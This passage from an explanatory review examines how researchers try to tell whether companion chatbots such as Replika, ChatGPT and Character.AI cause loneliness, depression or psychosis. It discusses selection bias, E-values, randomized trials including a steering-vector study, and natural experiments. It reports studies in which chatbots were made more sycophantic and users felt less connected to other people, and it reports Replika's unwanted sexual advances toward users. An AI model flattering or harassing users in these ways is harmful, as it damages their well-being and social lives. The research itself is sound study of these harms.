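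One comparison group had posted in forums about ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Another had posted about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant. The third had posted in forums about films and cute animals, but not about AI. Because people in the third group had no start date, the researchers gave them dates with the same spread over time as the Replika users' dates.

The researchers then used people's earlier posts to estimate how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on how often they had posted, the words they used, and how often they had expressed loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts. They compared people only with others who had a similar estimated likelihood, which left 1,984 Replika users. They then used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare how each group's language had changed. The table shows the extra rise among Replika users, in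 percentage points of posts.

| Language expressing | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice-assistant forums | Compared with no AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

If using any chatbot caused the harm, the gap between Replika users and the comparison group should be smaller when the comparison group also used chatbots. For loneliness and suicidal thoughts, the gap was larger. Either something specific to Replika was harmful, or people who look for a companion differ from people who look for a tool.

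A life event could produce the same result. Suppose 2 in every 100 of a man's posts are lonely until his partner leaves him. The rate rises to 8 in every 100 for the next four months, then returns to 2. One month after the breakup, he starts using Replika, which has no effect on him. His average for the year before he starts is (11 × 2 + 8)/12 = 2.5, and his average for the year after is (3 × 8 + 9 × 2)/12 = 3.5. If half of new users had been through something like this and the rest had not changed, the average rise would be 0.5 points, about the size of the real result for loneliness.

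A breakup in the last month would barely affect matching based on a whole year of posts. Yuan and colleagues also checked that the groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, but that check could also miss a sudden event just before someone starts using Replika. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out such events. Month-by-month results would help, because a rise that began before the first Replika post could not be an effect of starting Replika, provided that the first post marked the start of use.

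Someone could have used Replika for months before posting about it, and may have posted because something had gone wrong. When Replika's developer abruptly removed erotic role-play in early 2023, many users were distressed, and some may have joined the forums for that reason.

Some evidence goes against the life-event explanation. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months and asked about events such as breakups and moving home. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that participants did not use chatbots more after these events. But most participants did not use chatbots socially, so a general survey could miss a pattern among the few people who become attached to a companion chatbot.

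Matching can also make Replika look harmful when it isn't. It may pair persistently lonely Replika users with people elsewhere who were only having a lonely year. Over the following year, the comparison group would tend to recover while the Replika users stayed the same. The group averages that Yuan and colleagues report fit this account for loneliness, since lonely language seems to have changed little among Replika users and fallen in all three comparison groups.

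The study also measured the language of posts rather than diagnoses. Software labelled the posts, and in tests it was right about 90 percent of the time. Suppose that 10 posts in 1,000 expressed suicidal thoughts, and that the software was equally accurate for those posts and the rest. It would correctly flag 9 posts and wrongly flag 99. Because most flags would be wrong, a change in what people wrote about could affect the count even if nobody became more suicidal.

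The researchers also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots. One had used a chatbot to rehearse a conversation with a friend, while another no longer saw the need for friends. Both accounts could be accurate, but the Reddit averages cannot show how common either experience is.

### Who uses chatbots most intensively

Surveys that measure vulnerability directly can show how large the selection problem might be. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 and analyzed responses from 952. They used a questionnaire about unusual experiences, and the distress these caused, to identify people who might be at elevated risk of psychosis.

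People at risk were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI. Among those who had tried it, 22.0 percent of the at-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 9.9 percent of the others. At-risk users were also about twice as likely to see it as a therapist (46.5 versus 22.0 percent). Their individual sessions were not significantly longer. Selection might therefore be small in a study that compares users with non-users but large in one that compares heavy users with light users.

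Because the survey questioned people only once, chatbot use could have caused some of the unusual experiences. Still, any comparison of heavy and light users has to account for their difference in psychosis risk, whatever its cause.

Selection also appears among users of Character.AI. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 of them. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say that companionship was their main reason for using the service. Companionship users reported lower well-being, especially if they used the service intensively or disclosed a lot to it. But more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, so the direction of the association depended on which aspect of use the researchers examined.

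The survey behind Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) cannot establish the effect suggested in the headline. Zhang and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that unhappier people turn to chatbots for company more often and use them more heavily.

### Checks for hidden differences

Researchers can look for selection by testing an outcome that the chatbot could not have affected, called a negative control. If heavy users in 2026 broke more bones as children than light users did, chatbots cannot be the reason, and the two groups must have differed already. The best negative controls share causes with the outcome of interest. Childhood bullying would be more informative than height, for example, because bullying can lead to both loneliness and depression in adulthood.

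A measure of the same outcome from before anyone used a chatbot is often better still. Suppose that heavy users now score 1 point higher on the PHQ-9 than other people, but already scored 0.8 points higher in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the gap would otherwise have stayed constant, only 0.2 points could be an effect of chatbot use. Even equal scores in 2021 would not prove that the groups were alike when use began, because events such as a divorce in 2025 could have changed them in the meantime.

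Surveys can also compare people with themselves over time, as doctors do when they stop and restart a drug. A researcher can ask whether a person is lonelier after months of heavy chatbot use than after months of light use. Reverse causation remains a problem because a bad month can lead to more use, so researchers need to know whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

Folk and Dunn used four surveys to examine whether loneliness comes before chatbot use or after it. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and more social use also tended to precede greater isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, only the first pattern appeared, with disconnection preceding chatbot use. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is more consistent than the evidence for the reverse, though both could be true.

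When a hidden difference cannot be measured, researchers can calculate how strong it would need to be. The E-value, which the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, is the minimum strength that a hidden confounder would need in its links with both use and outcome to explain an association away. For a relative risk RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the January survey, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression. Odds exaggerate relative risk when an outcome is common, and 25.9 percent of the less frequent users had at least moderate depression. At that rate, an odds ratio of 1.29 corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.20, which gives

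E = 1.20 + √(1.20 × 0.20) ≈ 1.7.

A hidden trait could account for the whole association if it were 1.7 times as common among daily users and multiplied the risk of depression by 1.7, but only if nearly all daily users had it. A rarer trait would need stronger links to daily use or depression. In either case, the trait would need to have these links even after the adjustments the researchers had already made.

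Buck and Maheux's survey found a difference of that size. Among people who used AI several times a day, 46.9 percent were at elevated risk of psychosis, compared with 25.7 percent of less frequent users, a ratio of 1.8. At those rates, elevated psychosis risk would need to multiply the risk of depression by about 2.2 to explain the whole link. That is possible because, as Buck and Maheux point out, early symptoms of psychosis are also associated with a higher risk of other psychiatric disorders. Their participants were younger than those in the January survey, so this is only a rough guide, but selection remains a credible explanation. The E-value covers only confounding, not reverse causation or participants dropping out.

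### Adjusting for the wrong loneliness

Loneliness may lead people to chatbots, so it makes sense to compare users with equally lonely non-users, provided the researchers measured loneliness before use began. If they measured it afterwards, the comparison can hide harm that chatbot use caused by making people lonelier.

In an invented example, a chatbot raises the share of people who are lonely from 20 to 40 percent. Thirty percent of lonely people become depressed, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 non-users there are 140 cases of depression, and among 1,000 users there are 180, so the chatbot has caused 40 cases. But among lonely people, users and non-users have the same risk, and the same is true among people who are not lonely, so a researcher who adjusts for current loneliness will find no effect.

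The adjustment can even make a harmful chatbot look helpful. Some users are lonely only because the chatbot has replaced their friends, while lonely non-users are lonely for other reasons, such as bereavement. If bereavement also causes depression directly, lonely non-users will be more depressed than lonely users. This difference arises from comparing only lonely people and is not evidence that the chatbot protects anyone.

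AI use probably can affect loneliness. In a randomized trial, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*).

The same caution applies to time spent with other people. In *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users answered a second survey about a year later. At that point, those more engaged with chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. After the researchers adjusted for in-person contact, the remaining link between engagement and well-being was no longer statistically significant. They interpreted this as a sign that chatbots do harm by displacing human contact. A researcher who treated in-person contact as a background trait could interpret the same result as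 evidence that chatbots are harmless.

We can't tell from these data which of those readings is right, because the second survey measured engagement, contact and well-being at the same time. People who felt low might have withdrawn from friends and turned to chatbots. All the participants had also been using Character.AI before the first survey, so even the baseline measures could partly reflect its effects. To separate the effects of chatbot use from differences that existed beforehand, researchers need to recruit people before they start using chatbots.

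### When vulnerable people are also easier to harm

Selection and harm can occur together, and vulnerable people may be more likely both to use a chatbot heavily and to be harmed by it. Suppose that in the invented population, heavy use raises vulnerable people's yearly risk of a crisis from 4 to 6 percent and has no effect on anyone else. If everybody became a heavy user, there would be 100 extra crises per 100,000 people. Among those who choose heavy use, there are about 270 per 100,000, because a larger share of them are vulnerable.

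Both figures are correct. The average for all adults would matter to a government considering whether to encourage everyone to use chatbots, while the effect on current heavy users matters more to a company deciding whether to change its product. Even a researcher who correctly adjusts for vulnerability will understate the harm to the heaviest users if they publish only the average for all adults.

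Researchers therefore need separate estimates for vulnerable and less vulnerable people. In the emulated trial, Perlis and colleagues looked for differences in effect using a causal forest, a machine-learning method for finding groups that respond differently, and found no significant ones. But the method can use only traits that the survey measured. Also, if one in ten of the roughly 470 frequent users was especially vulnerable, any sign of greater harm would have had to come from about 47 people.

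## Randomized trials and dose-response in chatbot use

A randomized trial can separate a chatbot's effects from selection, but only for what the researchers assign. In some chatbot trials, researchers assign a voice or a topic and let participants decide how long to talk. Any finding about talking time is then as open to selection as a survey finding.

Dose-response is how an outcome changes as the amount or strength of an exposure rises. Epidemiologists often treat harm that rises steadily with the dose as a sign that the exposure causes it, but selection can produce the same pattern when people choose their own dose.

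### When participants choose the dose

In an invented trial, a chatbot has no effect on loneliness, and researchers ask everyone to use it for at least 5 minutes a day. Half of the participants have a bad month, talk to it for 10 minutes a day, and finish with an average loneliness score of 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 4. The others talk to it for 5 minutes a day and finish at 2.0. Each extra minute seems to add 0.12 points of loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct this, because the bad month began later. If the researchers had randomly assigned people to talk for 5 or 10 minutes, each group would have had about the same share of people having a bad month, and both would have averaged about 2.3.

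The best-known chatbot trial let its participants choose in this way. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of conversation, which was personal (such as reflecting on what one is grateful for), non-personal (such as how historical events shaped technology) or open-ended.

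The assigned conditions made no significant difference to loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic (excessive or compulsive) use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, whichever condition they were assigned. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, ranging from 1 minute to almost 28.

The first version of the study, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones. The later version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

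There was good reason to distrust the earlier findings, because the analysis held time spent with the chatbot constant even though the voices had increased it. Average daily use was 4.4 minutes for text, 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the engaging one. At six minutes a day, for example, the analysis compares text users who were unusually keen on the chatbot with typical users of the engaging voice.

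The first version's coefficient for time was 0.03. If the units are points per minute, each extra minute a day went with 0.03 points more loneliness. If this link came entirely from selection and the neutral voice had no effect, the adjustment would still make neutral-voice users look about 0.04 points less lonely than typists (1.2 × 0.03), which is the advantage the first version reported.

Fang and colleagues did not assign participants different amounts of chatbot use, so heavy use could still be harmful. The engaging voice did raise use by 1.8 minutes a day. If each extra daily minute added 0.03 points of loneliness, the voice would have added about 0.05 points, which is probably too small a difference to detect with groups of about 330 people. The trial therefore provides little evidence for or against harm from heavy use.

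### Setting the dose of warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned a dose of chatbot behaviour rather than of time. They varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have had experiences of its own or taking a personal interest.

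To control this behaviour they used a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, *v*, that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = original activations + λ*v*

Kirk's team found *v* using thousands of pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. They adjusted the numbers in *v* until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second more likely. The multiplier λ sets how much of *v* is added or subtracted. The trial used five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unmodified model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking).

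The researchers steered the models rather than giving them written instructions such as "be warm", because users can get a chatbot to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the chatbot seemed more relationship-seeking at each higher steering setting. The increase was roughly linear, and the replies stayed almost as coherent.

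Raising λ made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The trial therefore cannot show whether warmth or sycophancy caused its results.

For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned the setting of the dial, the topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy debates), and whether the chatbot could use a memory of earlier conversations. About 90 percent of participants completed the trial. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

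Attachment to the chatbot, the wish for AI companionship in future and ratings of how engaging the chatbot was all peaked at moderate warmth (about λ = 0.5) and were lower at λ = 1. The median commercial model released in 2025 corresponded to a setting of about 0.3, which is close to the peak.

This kind of curve complicates the usual reasoning about dose-response. Fang's participants did worse the more they used the chatbot, but selection could explain that. Kirk's participants did not grow steadily more attached as the dose rose, but the researchers had assigned the dose, so it clearly had an effect. A trial that compared only a neutral chatbot with an extremely warm one could have missed much of that effect.

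In the first session, people rated the warmer chatbots 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session they rated them only 4 points higher. Attachment did not decline in the same way. Users of the warmer chatbots were about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month in every group, faster with the warmer chatbots. Most of the growth came in the final week, so part of it may have been a reaction to the coming loss of daily access.

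People also felt less understood as the weeks went on, although warmer chatbots still scored higher. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, by contrast, people felt slightly more understood over time by both sycophantic and neutral chatbots. The two teams used different questions and models, so neither pattern is safe to generalize.

The table gives the mental health results and one result for behaviour. Emotional health combines depression, anxiety and general well-being, and social health combines loneliness and social connection.

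| Comparison | Outcome | Result | Randomized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer or colder chatbot | Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) | Yes |
| Warmer or colder chatbot | Social health | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) | Yes |
| Emotional or political topics | Emotional health | −0.06 SD (−0.11 to −0.01) | Yes |
| Memory or no memory | Both | No significant effect | Yes |
| A month of political topics or one session | Emotional health | +0.09 SD | No |
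| A month of emotional topics or one session | Emotional health | +0.01 SD (−0.04 to 0.07) | No |
| A month or one session | Choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot | About twice the odds | No |

Using a warmer chatbot for a month had no measurable effect on health. The narrow interval for emotional health makes a large average effect of warmth unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed politics. The difference was about as large as the improvement in well-being from quitting Facebook in the 2020 trial.

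We can't tell from that last comparison whether emotional conversations harmed people or political ones helped them. Only people who discussed politics finished better off than the single-session group, which suggests that the political conversations helped. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single session. People willing to complete a task every weekday for four weeks may differ from people who sign up for one session, and the daily routine or regular pay may also have helped them. The same caution applies to the finding that people were more likely to say goodbye after a month.

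The null result for memory helps separate the effects of personalization from those of interactivity. Participants noticed the memory, rating it 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without it. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend but did not change how likeable or engaging they found it. At least over four weeks, remembering facts about the user seems to matter less than critics might expect. A memory built up over years of private conversation could have a different effect.

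Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependence. They expressed the result as a number needed to harm, which is how many people would have to be exposed for one more person to show the pattern:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The difference between warmer and colder chatbots was about 4 percentage points, or one in 23 people. The difference between emotional and political topics was the same. Warm chatbots and emotional topics together made a difference of about 9 percentage points, or one in 11 people, which is a large effect if the pattern really indicates dependence.

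Growing sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less may not be a sign of dependence. The researchers sorted people by these two trends, which puts some people in every category even when the trends are mostly chance. The 23 percent of participants who showed the pattern were therefore not necessarily becoming dependent. The difference between the randomized groups is better evidence, but liking also has more room to fall when a chatbot starts out more appealing. None of the participants had a diagnosis of dependence, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction and make it easier to reach significance.

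### Assigning more use or less

Two trials from 2026 assigned the amount of chatbot use more directly. In the larger one, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants.

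People in the conversation group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and relatives, even though they found the conversations pleasant. Selection cannot explain these differences, because a computer assigned people to the groups at random.

The effects may still be small for any one person. The economists calculated in their published plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), that they could detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations if 8,000 people completed the trial.

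It is also unclear whether the chatbot's replies were responsible. The plan had listed rumination, or dwelling on one's problems, as one way the conversations might do harm. But someone told to go over their worries every day might ruminate just as much with a notebook, and the control group had no such task. Expectations could also have affected how lonely people said they were, though they would be less likely to change how many dinners people remembered eating alone.

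Zhao and colleagues instead randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked 36 services in participants' browsers. As in the Facebook trials, the control group's one-day break was meant to reduce differences in expectations and dropout.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, whose members also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, when they were free to use AI again, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group. Their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

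About 84 percent of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3 percent of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. If losing such conversations explains the result, a chatbot could make people slightly lonelier just by being useful, even if it doesn't flatter them or form a bond with them. Researchers found the same kind of displacement with older media.

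The result needs replication. About 26 percent of the control group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the 14-day group, and only about 70 percent of all participants answered the final survey. Participants also received a bonus of $80 for completing 14 days but less than $6 for completing one day. However, if the money had simply put people in a better mood, their emotional state should have improved as well, and it did not.

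Zhao and colleagues also found no sign that people who used AI for longer each day benefited more from stopping. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. Neither finding establishes whether the amount of use matters, because participants chose how much to use AI each day and when to open an account. But the lack of a link with daily use counts somewhat against reading Fang's results as evidence that each extra minute does harm.

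Adding personal conversations made people lonelier and removing AI made them less lonely, so the two trials agree in direction. But because they changed different kinds of use, their agreement is weaker evidence than if both had tested the same change.

### A chatbot, a stranger or a journal

Whether a chatbot seems to help also depends on what people do instead. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial with 296 students in their first semester of university. For two weeks, each student either texted another first-year student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to 404 Media, Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, and students sent it about 8 to 10 messages a day, roughly as many as those texting a peer sent to their partners.

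The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9 percent among students who texted a person and by about 2 percent in each of the other groups. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that students also needed a chance to give support, which a chatbot cannot really receive.

This trial is relevant to interactivity because it compares a chatbot with a journal, which cannot answer. If being answered were enough to relieve loneliness, the chatbot should have done better than the journal. But with about 100 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Human partners may also have done better partly because the pairs had briefly met in person first, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes.

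Chatbots eased loneliness in the earlier experiments that compared them with YouTube. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a 15-minute chat with a friendly, empathetic version reduced loneliness. A helpful but unempathetic version had a small effect, and one made deliberately useless had none. These studies measured loneliness around the time of the conversation, whereas the UBC team compared it before the trial and on day 15. Sam also improved students' mood in the short term. A chatbot can probably comfort someone briefly without making them less lonely two weeks later.

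Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games. Neither loneliness nor social health differed significantly between the groups. But only 155 people finished, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of the size that Zhao and colleagues found.

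Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said that it had affected their relationships more. They mostly described the effect as positive, and seeing the chatbot as humanlike was not linked to their scores on a separate scale of social health, though Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the finding may be cause for concern. The trial did not randomly assign how humanlike people found the chatbot, so this is another dose-response comparison without randomization.

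### Chatbots built for therapy

The clearest benefits come from chatbots designed as treatment. In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College reported a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on therapy dialogues. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting-list group.

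The 3.5-point difference is the estimated effect of being offered Therabot. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited Therabot with the full 6.1 points, even though people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because people on it know they are getting nothing yet. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion reported better well-being than students without one.

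These results are compatible with those of the French trial. Therabot's users had symptoms that could improve, and it offered them techniques from established therapies. Most people in a general sample have less to gain, and a daily conversation about personal matters with an ordinary chatbot is not a treatment. A lawmaker who cites Therabot to defend companion apps, or the French trial to attack therapy chatbots, is using evidence about a different product.

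### People and harms the trials leave out

These trials mostly lack the high-risk people at the centre of the public debate. Fang, Kirk and Zhao studied general samples of adults, and the Therabot team excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. Such exclusions protect participants, but a trial without high-risk people cannot show how a chatbot affects them. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC study, makes a similar point about benefits, saying that students have plenty of chances to meet people and that a companion chatbot might help someone more isolated, such as an elderly adult.

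The doses are small too. Fang's participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, whereas some people in the case reports talked to a chatbot through the night. If harm begins only after several hours a day, or only once someone has stopped seeing friends, a month-long trial of short daily sessions would miss it. Researchers cannot estimate the effect of heavier use by multiplying an effect per minute, because Kirk's curve shows that responses to a chatbot need not be linear.

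None of the trials had enough people to study suicide or psychosis, and nobody knows how well small changes in loneliness, mood or attachment predict a crisis.

Several trials also lack a randomized group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but acknowledged that holidays or the season could explain the drop. Kirk's randomized comparisons were all between chatbots. If every version of a chatbot did the same amount of harm, trials that only compared versions would find no difference.

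It is also getting harder to arrange a control group that doesn't use chatbots. When a control group carries on as usual, many of its members now use AI, which shrinks the difference between the groups. In the French trial, the control group could also have had personal conversations with AI, so the result measures the effect of encouraging more such conversations, not the effect of AI as a whole.

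### Trials that would be ethical

Researchers may randomly assign people to two options when there is real uncertainty about which is better for them. Many people at risk already use chatbots heavily, so researchers can study them without adding to their exposure.

One way to test whether chatbot use causes harm is to pay heavy users to cut back. Zhao's trial provides a model, although its participants were mostly not using AI for company. Someone attached to a companion chatbot might find a sudden break painful, and someone with suicidal thoughts might lose the only place where they talk about them. It would be safer to reduce use gradually, check on participants often and offer human support to both groups.

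Researchers could then estimate the effect of an assigned dose, even if people followed the instructions only partly:

effect per hour = difference in outcome between groups / difference in daily hours between groups

Suppose heavy users average three hours a day. Those paid to cut back fall to 1.2 hours while the others stay at three, and the paid group ends up 0.09 standard deviations less lonely than the others. Dividing 0.09 by the 1.8-hour reduction gives an estimated effect of 0.05 standard deviations per hour. This assumes that the payment affects loneliness only by reducing chatbot use, and that each hour has the same effect. Assigning several daily targets, such as three, two, one and zero hours, would test the second assumption and show the shape of the dose-response curve.

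Payment creates its own selection problem. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to find 625 participants, and took only those who would give up AI for $40 a week. The most attached users are the most likely to refuse, so the trial provides the least evidence about them. Offering much more money might recruit them, but it could also tempt people in financial trouble to accept a break they expect to find distressing.

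Comparing safer designs with standard ones avoids much of this difficulty. A company could give a random half of consenting users a version that flatters them less, questions unlikely beliefs or suggests a break late at night, while the rest kept their current version. Nobody would get a chatbot the researchers expected to be worse than their usual one, so the trial could include people at high risk.

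Ibrahim and colleagues ran a mild version of this comparison with ordinary adults. People who used a neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points on average. With a sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points. This narrowing statistically accounted for about 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction with social life. A company could test whether a less flattering design restores the gap among people who have used its product for years.

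A design meant to be safer could also backfire. A chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone mentions despair might protect the company but leave the user on their own. This uncertainty justifies randomization, but it also means an independent board should monitor the results and stop the trial if either version proves clearly worse. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm during any conversation, weekly educational material and a detailed explanation when the study ended. People at higher risk would need more, including a clinician who can respond the same day.

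## Natural experiments from bans, outages and model changes

Bans, outages and product changes affect the people the trials left out, including those who talk to a chatbot for hours a day. Users don't choose the timing, whereas in the Reddit study by Yuan and colleagues each person decided when to start using Replika. But a sudden change is useful only if it alters what people use and researchers have outcome data for an unaffected group. Researchers have not yet had both for mental health.

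| Event | Who was affected | Possible comparison group | What researchers have studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic role-play, February 2023 | Users worldwide, mainly paying subscribers | People who joined on different dates | Reddit posts and app reviews |
| Italy blocks ChatGPT, spring 2023 | Everyone in Italy | Nearby countries | Programmers' output |
| ChatGPT outage, December 2024 | Users worldwide | People asleep at the time | Reddit discussions |
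| OpenAI makes GPT-4o more sycophantic and reverses it, April 2025 | ChatGPT users | Users of other chatbots | Little beyond the public reaction |
| OpenAI replaces GPT-4o in August 2025 and retires it in early 2026 | ChatGPT users | Paying users who briefly got it back | Protest posts and scripted tests of the models |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Users under 18 | People just over 18 | Teenagers' reactions |

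### Italy's ban and ChatGPT's outages

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns, and the block lasted about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used it to study more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italians with users in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after it. In simplified form, their equation is

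output = *β* × ban + user + day + error

The variable "ban" is 1 for Italians after the block and 0 otherwise. The user term removes lasting differences between programmers, and the day term removes anything that changed in all four countries at once. The coefficient *β* is the difference-in-differences estimate.

The ban had no significant effect on output overall. Among less experienced users, the chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from a typical 23 percent, though this was only borderline significant. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no similar pattern when they repeated the analysis as if the ban had happened a week earlier or before Easter in 2022. Yet in the first version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they reported a sizable, short-lived fall in output. Even with a sudden ban and obvious comparison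 countries, the result can depend on how researchers analyse the data.

The same design would work for distress if researchers had a daily measure that was comparable across countries, such as calls to crisis lines. But they would probably have learned little from this ban, because ChatGPT was only four months old and few people can have been deeply attached to it. Rival chatbots also stayed available, and some Italians got round the block with software that hides a user's location.

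Outages are even shorter. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) examines Reddit discussions of the worldwide ChatGPT outage of December 2024 and describes frustration, humour and anxiety, but it has no comparison group. A few hours without a chatbot can't show much about loneliness or delusions, but they could show something about sleep. If an outage begins late in the evening in one time zone and at midday in another, researchers could use phone records to see whether people in the first time zone went to bed earlier than usual. That would be worth knowing because Ms. A spent a sleepless night with ChatGPT just before her first admission.

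### Replika's users after February 2023

In February 2023 the same Italian authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Many users regarded Replika as a romantic partner, and when they made advances, it now asked to change the subject.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the update. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of the posts in each period. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. Many posters blamed the update, and it clearly upset some people badly.

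The number of people the change upset is unknown. The posts came from 3,784 people, about 0.15 percent of the 2.5 million active users Replika had by the researchers' figures. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work can't establish causation. Posts per day quadrupled after the change, so the people posting afterwards may have differed from those posting before.

Some users probably benefited from the restriction. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) reports that complaints about Replika's unwanted sexual behaviour never exceeded 3 percent of app reviews and fell significantly after the restriction. Users whom Replika had stopped harassing had little reason to say so on a fan forum. The protest may also not reflect what most companion users care about. In *Me and My Bot* (2026), an analysis of Reddit's companion communities, fewer than 8 percent of posts about relationships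 with chatbots were mainly about sex or erotic role-play, although some forums forbid explicit posts.

The company created a better comparison on 24 March 2023, when it let people restore the old version, but only if they had joined before 1 February. Nobody could have chosen a joining date with that rule in mind, so people who joined in the last days of January should closely resemble those who joined in the first days of February. But all of them were newcomers when erotic role-play disappeared, so comparing them would show how access to it affects new users, and almost nothing about how losing it affected people who had been attached to Replika for years.

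### Why protest posts do not measure harm

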